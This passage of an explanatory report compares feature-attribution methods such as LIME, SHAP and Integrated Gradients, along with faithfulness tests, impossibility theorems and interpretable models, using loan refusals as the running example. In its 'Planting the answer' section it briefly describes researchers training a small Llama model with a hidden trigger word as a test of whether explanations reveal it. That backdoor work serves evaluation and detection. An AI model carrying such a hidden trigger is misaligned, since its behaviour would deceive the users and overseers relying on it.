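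The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets: criminal records with 7 features, German credit records with 20, news texts and photographs. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (the general-purpose version of SHAP), plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. On the news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On the photographs, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

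Some methods also agreed strongly, mostly those with similar aims. On the criminal records, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad (both return slopes), and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input (both return shares). The slope methods disagreed strongly with the share methods. When LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same segments of a photograph, rather than single pixels, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90 and 95% of their top segments matched.

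These scores need careful interpretation because chance agreement depends on the number of features. The criminal records have seven features, so any two lists of the top five share at least three, and 60% is the lowest possible score. The methods may also disagree for reasons other than answering different questions. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods make different errors.

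Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between explanation methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a treatment of missing features and other computational choices. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement across methods as a practical sign of robustness. That is reasonable for choosing which cases to examine first, but two versions of SHAP may agree because they estimate the same quantity. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. This spares users some confusion, but the agreement comes from changing the model, and two methods can still agree on something false.

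### When one method gives different results

Random sampling is the simplest cause of instability, and using more samples reduces it. The resulting variation can be large enough to hide real effects. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how explanations of 120 cases changed when numeric features, such as an exact income, were replaced with a few broad ranges. With five or more ranges, LIME's results changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. SHAP's results changed more clearly. With three ranges of equal width, the median shift was about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the list. The top of the ranking stayed the same, so a person who saw only the three main features would not have noticed the change.

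Explanations are harder to judge when the cases are nearly identical. In the earlier example of a model whose score is the smaller of two numbers, the gradient gives all the credit to the first number when the inputs are 1.00 and 1.01, and to the second when they are 1.01 and 1.00. Both explanations are right, even though the inputs have barely changed. Stability is also not enough to make an explanation useful, since a program that always answered "income" would be perfectly stable.

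Some methods are far steadier than others, though. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of small, specialised tests, one of which uses networks whose slopes change abruptly. This test measures the largest change in the attributions after a tiny change in the input. For trained networks, that change averaged 97 for gradients multiplied by the input, 18 for Integrated Gradients and 1.0 for Shapley values estimated by sampling. The Shapley calculation compares outputs for whole combinations of features, so a sudden change in slope at one point affects it less.

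When a bank retrains its model, the explanations may also change even if the predictions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model whose predictions agreed and found that the attributions could differ. This isn't a fault in SHAP, because two models can reach the same score in different ways. But a bank can't reuse last year's explanations after replacing the model.

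### Deleting the important features

A programmer can test whether an explanation matches the model by removing the features the explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the model's confidence in its original prediction drops. This drop is called comprehensiveness. A related test, sufficiency, measures how much of that confidence remains when the model is given only those features.

The flaw in these tests is that a removed feature has to be replaced with something. A photograph with grey holes, or a sentence with half its words missing, may be unlike anything in the training data. The network may then change its answer because of the holes, not because it lost important information. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also shows that the rankings of attribution methods in these tests depend heavily on what fills the gaps, such as noise or a reconstruction of the missing part.

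Even with realistic inputs, the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a bank gives 8 penalty points to anyone with a bankruptcy, a court judgment for debt, or both, and 1 point for a recent change of address. An applicant with all three has 9 points. Deleting the bankruptcy changes nothing, because the judgment still brings 8 points, while deleting the change of address lowers the total to 8. The explanation "change of address" therefore scores higher than "bankruptcy" on comprehensiveness. It scores lower on sufficiency, because the change of address alone gives 1 point and the bankruptcy alone gives 8.

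Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three standard tests. The third test is infidelity, which uses the attributions to predict how the output will respond to changes in the input:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Either method can be more accurate, depending on which changes the tester chooses to average over. If the only change is to raise the refused applicant's income by 10, the true gain is 6 points. The gradient predicts 6 and the Shapley values predict 8. If the only change is instead to swap both features for those of the comfortable customer, the true gain is 26 points. The Shapley values predict 26 and the gradient predicts 22.

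Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general requirement to reflect the model accurately leaves some choices open, and that these have to be made according to the explanation's purpose. They do not conclude that faithfulness is meaningless. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in credit refusal notices, which ranks sets of reasons by their average Shapley contribution against a baseline. The rules and purpose of the notices supported some of the procedure's choices but did not justify others.

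### Retraining without them

The ROAR ("remove and retrain") test deals with unrealistic inputs by training a new model. The tester deletes the supposedly important features throughout the data, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. Deleting important features should reduce accuracy more than deleting random ones. According to *Position*, many popular methods did no better than random choice in the original 2019 ROAR benchmark, and their ranking varied between datasets.

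Those results are weaker evidence against the explanations than they seem, because the retrained model can use other inputs that carry the same information as the removed ones. At the invented bank from the previous section, every customer with no missed payments had an income of 60 and every customer with two had an income of 40. A model retrained without missed payments could predict the scores perfectly from income alone, so an explanation that correctly named missed payments would fail the test. Sarpong and Commey still consider retraining one of the more defensible tests, because it controls for unrealistic inputs. However, each measurement requires training a new model, which an outsider who can only submit applications to a bank's model can't do.

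### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Saliency maps show attributions as an image, with the important pixels highlighted. The researchers replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. A method that explains what the network has learned should produce a very different map after the parameters are randomized.

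Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight coarse regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back to the image, failed. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by GradCAM's, also failed. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model.

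With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of the attributions by size stayed similar. But their signs became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies slopes by the input's difference from a baseline, so the shape of the input shows through whatever the slopes are. Someone looking only at the picture could easily mistake a random network's map for an explanation.

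In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images. These networks learned no general connection between images and labels. Gradients and GradCAM again produced clearly different maps. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which looks sensible even though the labels were arbitrary.

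*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified these results. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. The original failures depended partly on the choice of images, because almost any map will outline the object in a picture that contains only one.

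Passing the test is weak evidence, because a program that returned fresh random noise each time would also pass, since its maps would change when the network did. A complementary test, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025) credits to Kindermans and colleagues, alters the inputs and the model together so that the model's behaviour stays the same. Any change in the explanation then counts as a fault. A method with a fixed baseline of zero can fail this test for the same reason that recoding men from 0 to 1 changed the attribution for sex in the earlier linear model.

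### Planting the answer

A tester can also create a model with a known habit and check whether the explanations reveal it. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Here is the share of the attribution that landed on the trigger word, for the version of the model that obeyed it most reliably:

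| Method | Share on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 100% |
| Shapley values by sampling | 67% |
| LIME | 37% |
| KernelSHAP | 14% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4% |

Deleting one word at a time suits this task perfectly because a single word controls the response. If the prompt contained two triggers, each sufficient on its own, this method would find neither, just as deleting the bankruptcy left the penalty at 9 points. A plausible reason for the poor result of Integrated Gradients is that the points on its path between a blank and the actual word don't correspond to any word.

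In a version of the model that responded to the trigger less reliably, no method put more than 8% of the attribution on the trigger word. This result is hard to interpret because testers know what habit they planted, but not what else the model uses. The same problem arose with images of shapes on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds gave no clue to the shape, the three methods tested on a convolutional network placed about 95% of the attribution inside the shape. When the backgrounds did give a clue, the network learned to use it and the figure fell to about 50%, so the methods detected the shortcut. For a vision transformer, another type of network, the figure was only about 70% even without the clue. The researchers suspect that the transformer relied more on the background, but the methods could also have been wrong.

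Lee and colleagues avoided this doubt in their tests on tabular data by setting the networks' parameters by hand. When the network only added up weighted features, every method recovered the weights exactly or almost exactly. On networks in which one feature could cancel another, the average squared error was 0.06 for Shapley values by sampling and 0.47 for KernelSHAP. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so a gap this large suggests that the approximation is at fault. This is a real failure of faithfulness, but a user can reduce it with more computation. The tests also revealed a bug in how Captum, a popular software library, implements DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. Fixing it reduced an error score from 63 to zero.

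Even here, the correct answer depends on a convention. Lee and colleagues derived it by setting features to a reference value, usually zero. Suppose a tester took the refused loan applicant and replaced one feature at a time with the comfortable customer's value. The "true" attributions would be −6 for income and −16 for missed payments, and the Shapley values of −8 and −18 would count as errors, although they are correct by their own definition.

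Other tests look inside large networks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features of a language model (patterns in its activations) with the effects of changing those features directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients correlated modestly with the size of the effects, between 0.26 and 0.28, but the researchers could not distinguish their correlation with the direction, meaning whether a feature pushed the output up or down, from chance. For the simpler of two classifiers that read these features, the classifier's own weights matched the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

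### Models that add up

Correct attributions are easier to define for a model that is a sum of separate functions, because each function's output is the contribution of the features it uses. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, generated 2,000 such formulas and also trained additive models on real data. Some of the trained models were generalized additive models (GAMs), which in this study add up smooth curves, and others added up the outputs of small neural networks. When a function used several features, the researchers compared only the total contribution of those features, because there is no unique way to divide it among them.

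They measured the cosine distance between the true contributions and the explanation. The distance is 0 when the two lists of numbers are in the same proportions, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are exactly opposite.

| Data and model | LIME | SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices, neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
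| Reoffending records, GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 | not tested |
| Reoffending records, neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 | not tested |
| Home credit applications, GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 | not tested |
| Home credit applications, neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 | not tested |
| Handwritten digits, neural networks | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

The SHAP column refers to KernelSHAP, whose results on tabular data are almost perfect. This is strong evidence that the software works on models like these, but the test also suits the method, because when a model is a sum of one function per feature, a feature's marginal Shapley value is by definition its contribution minus its average contribution. On the generated formulas, errors grew for all methods as the number of features and interactions increased. The methods also often failed to produce any explanation. SHAP explained 91% of the formulas and LIME only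 39%. LIME failed mostly because its altered copies of the inputs fell outside the range where a formula was valid.

Some of the other errors arise because the methods measure something different from the contributions they were tested against. The conditional version of SHAP is designed to spread credit to correlated features, so it can't match contributions that follow the model's arithmetic. LIME returns slopes, which Carmichael and Scheirer multiplied by the feature values to get contributions. For a curve such as x² at x = 3, the slope is 6 and the product is 18, but the contribution is 9, so even a perfect slope would look wrong. This only partly excuses LIME, since many users read its output as contributions and would be misled in the same way.

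The study also tested whether explanations whose parts add up closely to the prediction are more likely to get the individual parts right. The correlation across methods between these two kinds of accuracy depended on the data and model, ranging from 0.2 for the home credit GAM to 1.0. A bank that checked only the totals could therefore choose a method that gets the parts wrong.

### Explanation tools for consumer credit

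The most relevant test for loan refusals is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab and professors at Stanford. It tested explanation software from seven companies, along with open-source tools, on the same four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, a set of boosted trees and a large neural network with hundreds of features. Four of the companies also supplied models of their own. The data were real credit records from an American credit bureau, covering 2009 to 2017.

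The study treated a predicted default risk above 10% as a refusal. Each company received data on 3,000 applicants above that threshold and named four features behind each refusal. The researchers had no correct explanations to compare these with, so they used two indirect tests. In the first, they improved the four features and checked whether the predicted risk fell more than it did after improving random features, or features closely correlated with the four. In the second, they found applicants with similar values for the four features and checked whether the model would refuse them too.

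Some tools passed both tests on simple and complex models, while others did no better than random features. The successful tools all used a version of SHAP and selected the features that raised the predicted risk most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked features by the size of their SHAP values regardless of sign, did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Ignoring the sign is a serious mistake when explaining a refusal. The loan applicant's income counted in their favour when compared with the barely approved customer, but a tool that used only size could still list it as a reason for refusal.

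The tools that passed also tended to agree with each other. They disagreed more about complex models, but most of that disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related features. For example, one tool might list mortgage payments that were 30 days late and another those 60 days late, but both belong under "mortgage delinquency". This result is much more favourable than the one for news texts, and it concerns the kind of data that lenders use.

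The study has limits that matter for a regulator. Its tests could rank the tools against each other and against random choice, but could not show that the four features were the most important ones. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide some feature names, so they could not check how a lender turns features into the reasons printed on a notice.

In a separate task, the companies suggested changes that could get each applicant approved within a year. For the complex models, a few changes of realistic size were often not enough. The explanations could still be faithful, because when a model spreads its decision over hundreds of features, the four largest contributions can be correctly identified and still account for too little of the risk to reverse the refusal.

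## Can any post-hoc method work for every complex model?

Some of the failures in the previous section came from rough approximations or software bugs, which better engineering can fix. Others would remain even if the software computed every number exactly. An attribution reduces a model to one number per feature, and very different models can produce the same numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, as a result, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't reliably show how a complex model behaves near a given case.

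### One attribution, two opposite models

The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² each have a single feature, and both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the feature an attribution of 1 in both models, because no other feature can account for the difference in output. But at the input, f is rising with a slope of 1, while g is falling with a slope of −1. Someone who knows only the attribution can't tell whether raising the feature would raise the output.

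Two models can also behave identically near the input and get different attributions. Let k(x) equal x for inputs above 0.5 and 5 − 9x for inputs below. Near 1, k is the same function as f. But k outputs 5 at the baseline, so its attribution is 1 − 5 = −4, which has the opposite sign from f's because the two models differ far from the input.

### From one feature to many

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, also called the efficiency axiom, means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, since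 it can give credit to a phone brand that the model ignores. But with only one feature it agrees with marginal SHAP, so it fails on f and g too.

For all the user knows, a neural network might depend on income alone. Linearity reduces the problem to one feature, and completeness sets income's attribution to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output for the baseline. Changing the model's output at incomes far from the applicant's changes that average, and therefore the attribution, without changing the model's behaviour near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any number, some model has that behaviour and gives income that number as its attribution.

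The proof assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, which is usually true. It also assumes a class of models rich enough to contain the bent curves. Two straight pieces outside the neighbourhood are enough, so ordinary neural networks qualify but linear models do not.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a limit on statistical tests. A user sees the attribution and has to decide whether the model rises or falls with income near the applicant. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer if the model is rising, and sensitivity is the same probability if it is falling, each for the least favourable model of its kind. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its attributions,

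specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip is right with probability 0.5 about each function, for a total of 1. A user who relies on the attribution can't do better on f and g. Both have an attribution of 1, so the user answers "falling" with the same probability p for both, and is right with probability 1 − p about f and p about g, which also add up to 1.

The plain gradient distinguishes f from g, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients at detecting whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the prediction. How small the change must be depends on the model, because the prediction curve can be flat at the applicant's exact income and steep one euro above it.

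### Eight datasets

A theorem about all possible networks might not apply to the networks people train, so the researchers also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 test cases. They then tested whether the attributions could predict if raising a feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and ran the network on the modified inputs.

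SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but in many other cases they were no better than guessing. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image result matters less for explanations in practice, because the tests treated each pixel as a separate feature and people don't plan changes to single pixels.

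The first test also relied on the assumption that a high attribution is a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This would fail even on a linear model, where a feature's SHAP value is its slope multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. An applicant with a below-average income therefore gets a negative attribution for income even if more income always helps, as happened to the refused loan applicant (−8). A more careful user would first divide the SHAP value by that difference to get the slope.

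This probably helps explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average case as its baseline than with every feature at its minimum. No value is below the minimum, so with that baseline the sign of the attribution matches the sign of the slope in any linear model. The theorem also applies to users who divide the attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, since they get 1 for both f and g. The experiments didn't test this more careful reading, so they leave open how well it would work on trained networks.

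### What an explanation rules out

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues leaves out gradients, anchors and counterfactuals. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, cover these as well, with a definition that applies to any kind of explanation. They start with the class of models that the bank might be using, as far as the recipient knows. The prediction rules out the models that would have given the applicant a different score. The explanation may rule out more. Let F_predict be the models left after the prediction, and F_explain those left after the explanation. Now draw a random sample S of other cases and list every combination of predictions that the remaining models could make for them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, the list has a chance of getting shorter:

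Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative, so the definition also requires informativeness, which depends on what the recipient already knows. If the recipient knows that the model is linear, the gradient is informative because, together with the score, it determines the model completely. If the recipient knows only that the model is linear except for tiny wiggles, the gradient is useless, because a wiggle too small to affect any decision can have any slope.

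The same reasoning gives the following results for tabular data.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slopes; any polynomial | Limits on both slopes and curvature |
| Marginal SHAP | A decision tree of any depth; a GAM made of such trees | The tree's maximum depth |
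| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's maximum depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A decision tree of any depth; any continuous function | The tree's maximum depth; or a limit on how fast the score changes, plus the counterfactual's own score |

The result for GAMs is surprising, because Carmichael and Scheirer found SHAP almost perfect on additive models. Both findings are right. SHAP correctly measures what an income of 40 contributes relative to the average, but if the curve for income can jump anywhere, this number doesn't help predict what an income of 41 would contribute.

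The proof for general trees relies on the fact that an applicant's marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If every feature is continuous, a random sample almost certainly contains no such people. A deep enough tree can therefore produce the reported SHAP values through its outputs for people who do share a value, and still predict anything for the sample. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap).

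The first version, from August 2025, had the bolder title *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* and presented its results as a mathematical rejection of the idea that every model can be explained. The November 2026 version turns the title into a question. It treats the general claim that only simple models allow useful explanations of every case as an informal conjecture, and proves one form of it. Its answer to whether post-hoc explanations are wrong or useless is "No". The new title fits the results better, because anchors with a precision of exactly 100% and counterfactuals guaranteed to be the closest are informative explanations even for trees of any depth.

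The definition also changed. In the first version, an explanation qualified if it reduced the remaining models' Rademacher complexity, which is their ability to fit random labels. An explanation that fails the new definition also fails the old one, so the negative results are now stronger.

### Are trained models that bad?

Both theorems allow for models that no bank is likely to train. The recipient has to rule out with certainty even a tree that treats an income of €40,000.00 differently from one of €40,000.01. Many lenders could easily rule out such a tree. For example, if the training software requires at least 20 past customers at each end point, the tree can't have a branch for just one person.

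The proofs also assume that every feature is continuous, but in real credit data many people share the same number of missed payments. Günther and colleagues show that marginal SHAP is informative for models that are constant within the cells of a known grid, which is closer to the situation with credit data. Marginal SHAP stops being informative if two features always move together, because it then depends partly on combinations that never occur, such as customers with an income of 40 and no missed payments in the earlier phone example.

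The positive results can be just as remote from practice. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep, is equivalent to a single tree at most 3,000 questions deep. Because its depth is limited, SHAP counts as informative about it under the definition. But the proof guarantees this only for samples of around 2³⁰⁰⁰ cases, a number with 904 digits. An explanation also meets the definition if it carries any information at all, and Günther and colleagues leave the question of how much it carries to future research.

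An average over models would be more relevant to practice than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues studied the curves axⁿ − x at an input of 1, where a is a standard normal random number, and found conditions under which the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Suppose n is 2 and half of the baseline population is at −0.8 and half at 0.8. The attribution is 0.36a − 1, which is positive if a is above 2.78, while the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. The signs disagree when a is between these values, which happens about 31% of the time. If the whole baseline is at 0.8, the attribution becomes 0.36a − 0.2 and the signs disagree only 2% of the time. A baseline close to the input makes the attribution behave more like a slope, so the choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method.

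The FinRegLab study is the best evidence that trained models can be better than the worst case. In it, some SHAP-based tools passed both tests even on complex credit models. This doesn't contradict the experiments on eight datasets, because SHAP can be useful for one question and poor at another on the same model. Improving the features that raise an applicant's risk most is close to the comparison SHAP makes, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues asked about small movements in either direction.

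*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes from a separate, computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, complete and stable under retraining all at once.

An explanation method that is usually right may be good enough for a developer looking for bugs. It may not be good enough for someone refused a loan, who receives a single explanation and can't tell whether it is wrong. Günther and colleagues similarly accept post-hoc explanations as heuristics for debugging and exploring data, but not where recipients expect to rely on them.

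### Adding a range of validity

A bank can make an explanation informative by adding facts about the model, such as how far the explanation holds. Günther and colleagues propose reporting a gradient together with a radius r around the applicant and a limit δ on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. The gradient is then informative even if the model could be any smooth function with limited slopes.

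In the loan formula, moving any distance from the applicant changes the gradient by exactly 0.2 times that distance (counting one missed payment as equal to a thousand euros), so δ is 0.2. The gradient's prediction for a change of size d is then wrong by at most δ/2 × d², or 0.1d². If income rises by 5, the gradient predicts a gain of 3 points with an error of at most 2.5, so the applicant can be sure that the score will rise. But to get the loan, income has to rise by about 11.7. The gradient correctly predicts a gain of 7 points for this, but the guarantee allows an error of up to 13.6, so the applicant can't use it to determine whether the raise would be enough.

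A lender can also restrict the model itself by training it so that more income never lowers the score. The model then cannot be a function like g, and the applicant knows the direction of income's effect before seeing any attribution.

### Proving that some features are enough

Showing that an anchor has a precision of exactly 100% requires a proof, since sampling can always miss an exception. Computer scientists call explanations with such a proof formal. The most common kind identifies a sufficient set of features, meaning that every input that shares the applicant's values for those features gets the same decision. The refused applicant's two missed payments are not sufficient, because someone with two missed payments and an income of 60 would get the loan. The income of 40 isn't sufficient either, because without missed payments the score would be 40, enough to get the loan. Together,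 the two features guarantee the refusal.

Many researchers therefore limit the guarantee to inputs close to the one being explained. If income can vary by at most 10 and the number of missed payments by at most one, the two missed payments are sufficient by themselves, because the highest score is 50 × 0.6 = 30. This smaller explanation is easier to use but no longer covers the person with an income of 60.

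For larger models, a program called a verifier searches for a counterexample or proves that there is none. The standard procedure starts with all the features and goes through them one by one, dropping each feature if the verifier proves that the remaining ones are still sufficient. The final set contains nothing superfluous, but it may not be the smallest sufficient set. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least 6 penalty points, and an applicant has 6 for a bankruptcy and 3 for each of two unpaid bills. If the procedure drops the bankruptcy first, it ends up with the two bills, although the bankruptcy alone would have been enough.

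Finding the smallest set is much harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises the known results on how hard these problems are to compute. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, so the time every known algorithm needs can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. For neural networks it is harder still (Σ₂ᴾ-hard), because the program has to search through sets of features and solve an NP-hard problem to check each one. A set with no superfluous features is easy to find for a decision tree. The closest counterfactual, if closeness means changing the fewest features, is also easy to find for a tree but NP-hard for a network.

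Critics of formal explanations object that an explanation that holds without exception can require so many features that it tells people little. Allowing some exceptions, as ordinary anchors do, shortens the explanation but makes an exact search harder. Even for a single decision tree, it is NP-hard to find a set of features that guarantees the decision with a given probability and contains no unnecessary features. One reason is that adding a feature can either raise or lower this probability, so a program can't find such a set simply by dropping features one by one.

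These are worst cases too, and solvers often do better. There are formal methods for decision trees, linear models and tree ensembles. For boosted trees, *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how to translate each path through each tree into a logical formula, so that a solver can analyse the whole ensemble. Explanations for neural networks take longer to compute. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), a standard verified explanation took about 45 minutes for a handwritten digit and over seven hours for a small colour photograph, with networks far smaller than those in commercial use. Keeping every feature that the verifier failed to prove unnecessary gave a weaker guarantee, but it made the computation much faster and the explanations less than 3% larger.

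The model's structure matters more than the verifier's speed. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) found an efficient way to get the smallest sufficient set for GAMs whose curves are small neural networks. Their method first works out how far each feature could push the score towards the opposite decision within its allowed range. Suppose these pushes are 1, 2, 3 and 9 points, and the applicant's score is more than 6 but less than 9 points from the threshold. The first three features can vary freely, because together they push the score by at most 6 points, so the fourth feature is the whole explanation. This works because the features don't interact, so their worst cases add up.

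Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-hard again when features interact, even if each function in the sum uses only a small, fixed number of them. It stays manageable if the interactions form small separate groups, or under a stricter definition of sufficiency. Under the stricter definition, if income appears in two of the functions, the program checks the worst income for each function separately, as if an applicant could have two incomes at once. The resulting explanation may include more features than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

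Refaeli and colleagues tested models whose features interact in small groups on nine tabular datasets, two of them about credit. The table compares their method with the standard procedure of dropping features in a fixed order. The guarantees apply only within a small neighbourhood of each case.

| Dataset | Method | Average share of features in the explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records | Smallest set | 31% | 3.6 minutes |
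| German credit records | Standard procedure | 66% | 51 minutes |
| Home-equity credit applications | Smallest set | 21% | 12 minutes |
| Home-equity credit applications | Standard procedure | 55% | 50 minutes |

Taking a few minutes per case is practical for a disputed refusal, but would require a lot of computing time for millions of routine ones. A bank can achieve these times only if it builds the model with such explanations in mind. For large networks not built this way, the theory suggests that exact explanations are unlikely to be feasible, and verifiers still work only on fairly small models.

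### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. If the refused applicant asks whether an income of 50 would have been enough, the bank can find out by running the model once with that income, without computing an attribution.

Questions about a whole range of inputs take more runs. Suppose a user wants to know whether a feature has any effect within a distance δ of its current value. The program tries n random values and reports an effect if it finds one. It never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of detecting an effect of size ε as

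1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five runs find the effect 92% of the time. For ten features that can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, a detection rate above 90% takes an estimated 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The formula also requires a known limit L, similar to the limits that make explanations informative in the work of Günther and colleagues. Even if L is known, the impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because it holds for models with such a limit.

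Boosted trees have no limit L, since their output jumps at each threshold, but a bank can read the thresholds from the trees. An ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep, contains at most 31,500 questions. Even if all of them concerned income, they would create at most 31,501 income intervals, and the score is constant within each. Running the model once per interval gives the exact effect of every possible income on this applicant's score. Covering income and missed payments together could take up to about 248 million runs, although an ensemble that uses many other features would need far fewer.

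Direct queries work best for questions such as whether a particular raise would be enough for approval, which attributions answer worst. They don't provide a list of reasons for someone who has no specific question yet, and they can't show whether the bank's rule is justified. The applicant usually has no access to the model, so the bank has to run the queries and find out which changes the applicant could make.

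## How much accuracy does an interpretable model cost?

A bank that uses an interpretable model can explain each loan refusal exactly, because the model's own computation is the explanation. But the bank then can't use models that people can't read, some of which may predict better. The loss of accuracy depends mostly on the data. It is often very small for yes-or-no predictions from tables of meaningful features, such as credit records. It tends to be larger for predictions of quantities and for raw images and text.

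### Trees, rule lists and points

Small decision trees give the most direct explanations, because the reasons for a prediction are the conditions along one branch. A tree with only eleven end points can reproduce all the loan formula's decisions for customers with up to five missed payments. It splits first on the number of missed payments and then compares income with a threshold: 31 for none, 38.75 for one, about 51.7 for two, and so on. The refused applicant, with an income of 40 and two missed payments, ends up at "two missed payments, income below 51.7", which gives both the reason for the refusal and an income that would reverse it.

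The tree doesn't reproduce the scores, though, because it would need a separate end point for every income to do so. This helps explain why simple models lose more accuracy when they predict quantities.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that are tried in order until one fits. Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues wrote an algorithm, CORELS, that finds the list that best balances accuracy and length, and proves that no better one exists. Using the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules for predicting whether someone would be arrested again within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program for American courts that can draw on more than 130 factors.

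Doctors use a similar format, the scoring system, which adds up a few whole-number points. One example is 2HELPS2B, which scores the risk of seizures. appliedAI's *interpretability tradeoff*, a set of seminar slides, describes it as equal in accuracy to the state of the art. Doctors can overrule the score or recalibrate it with new variables.

Ordinary tree software picks the best question at each step and never revises it. Newer programs such as GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) search for the best small tree as a whole. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found that GOSDT's trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and almost as accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train.

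### Adding up curves

A generalized additive model (GAM) gives points for each feature separately and adds them up:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, usually the average score, and each f is a curve that turns the value of one feature into points. The curves can have any shape, whereas a linear model only allows straight lines.

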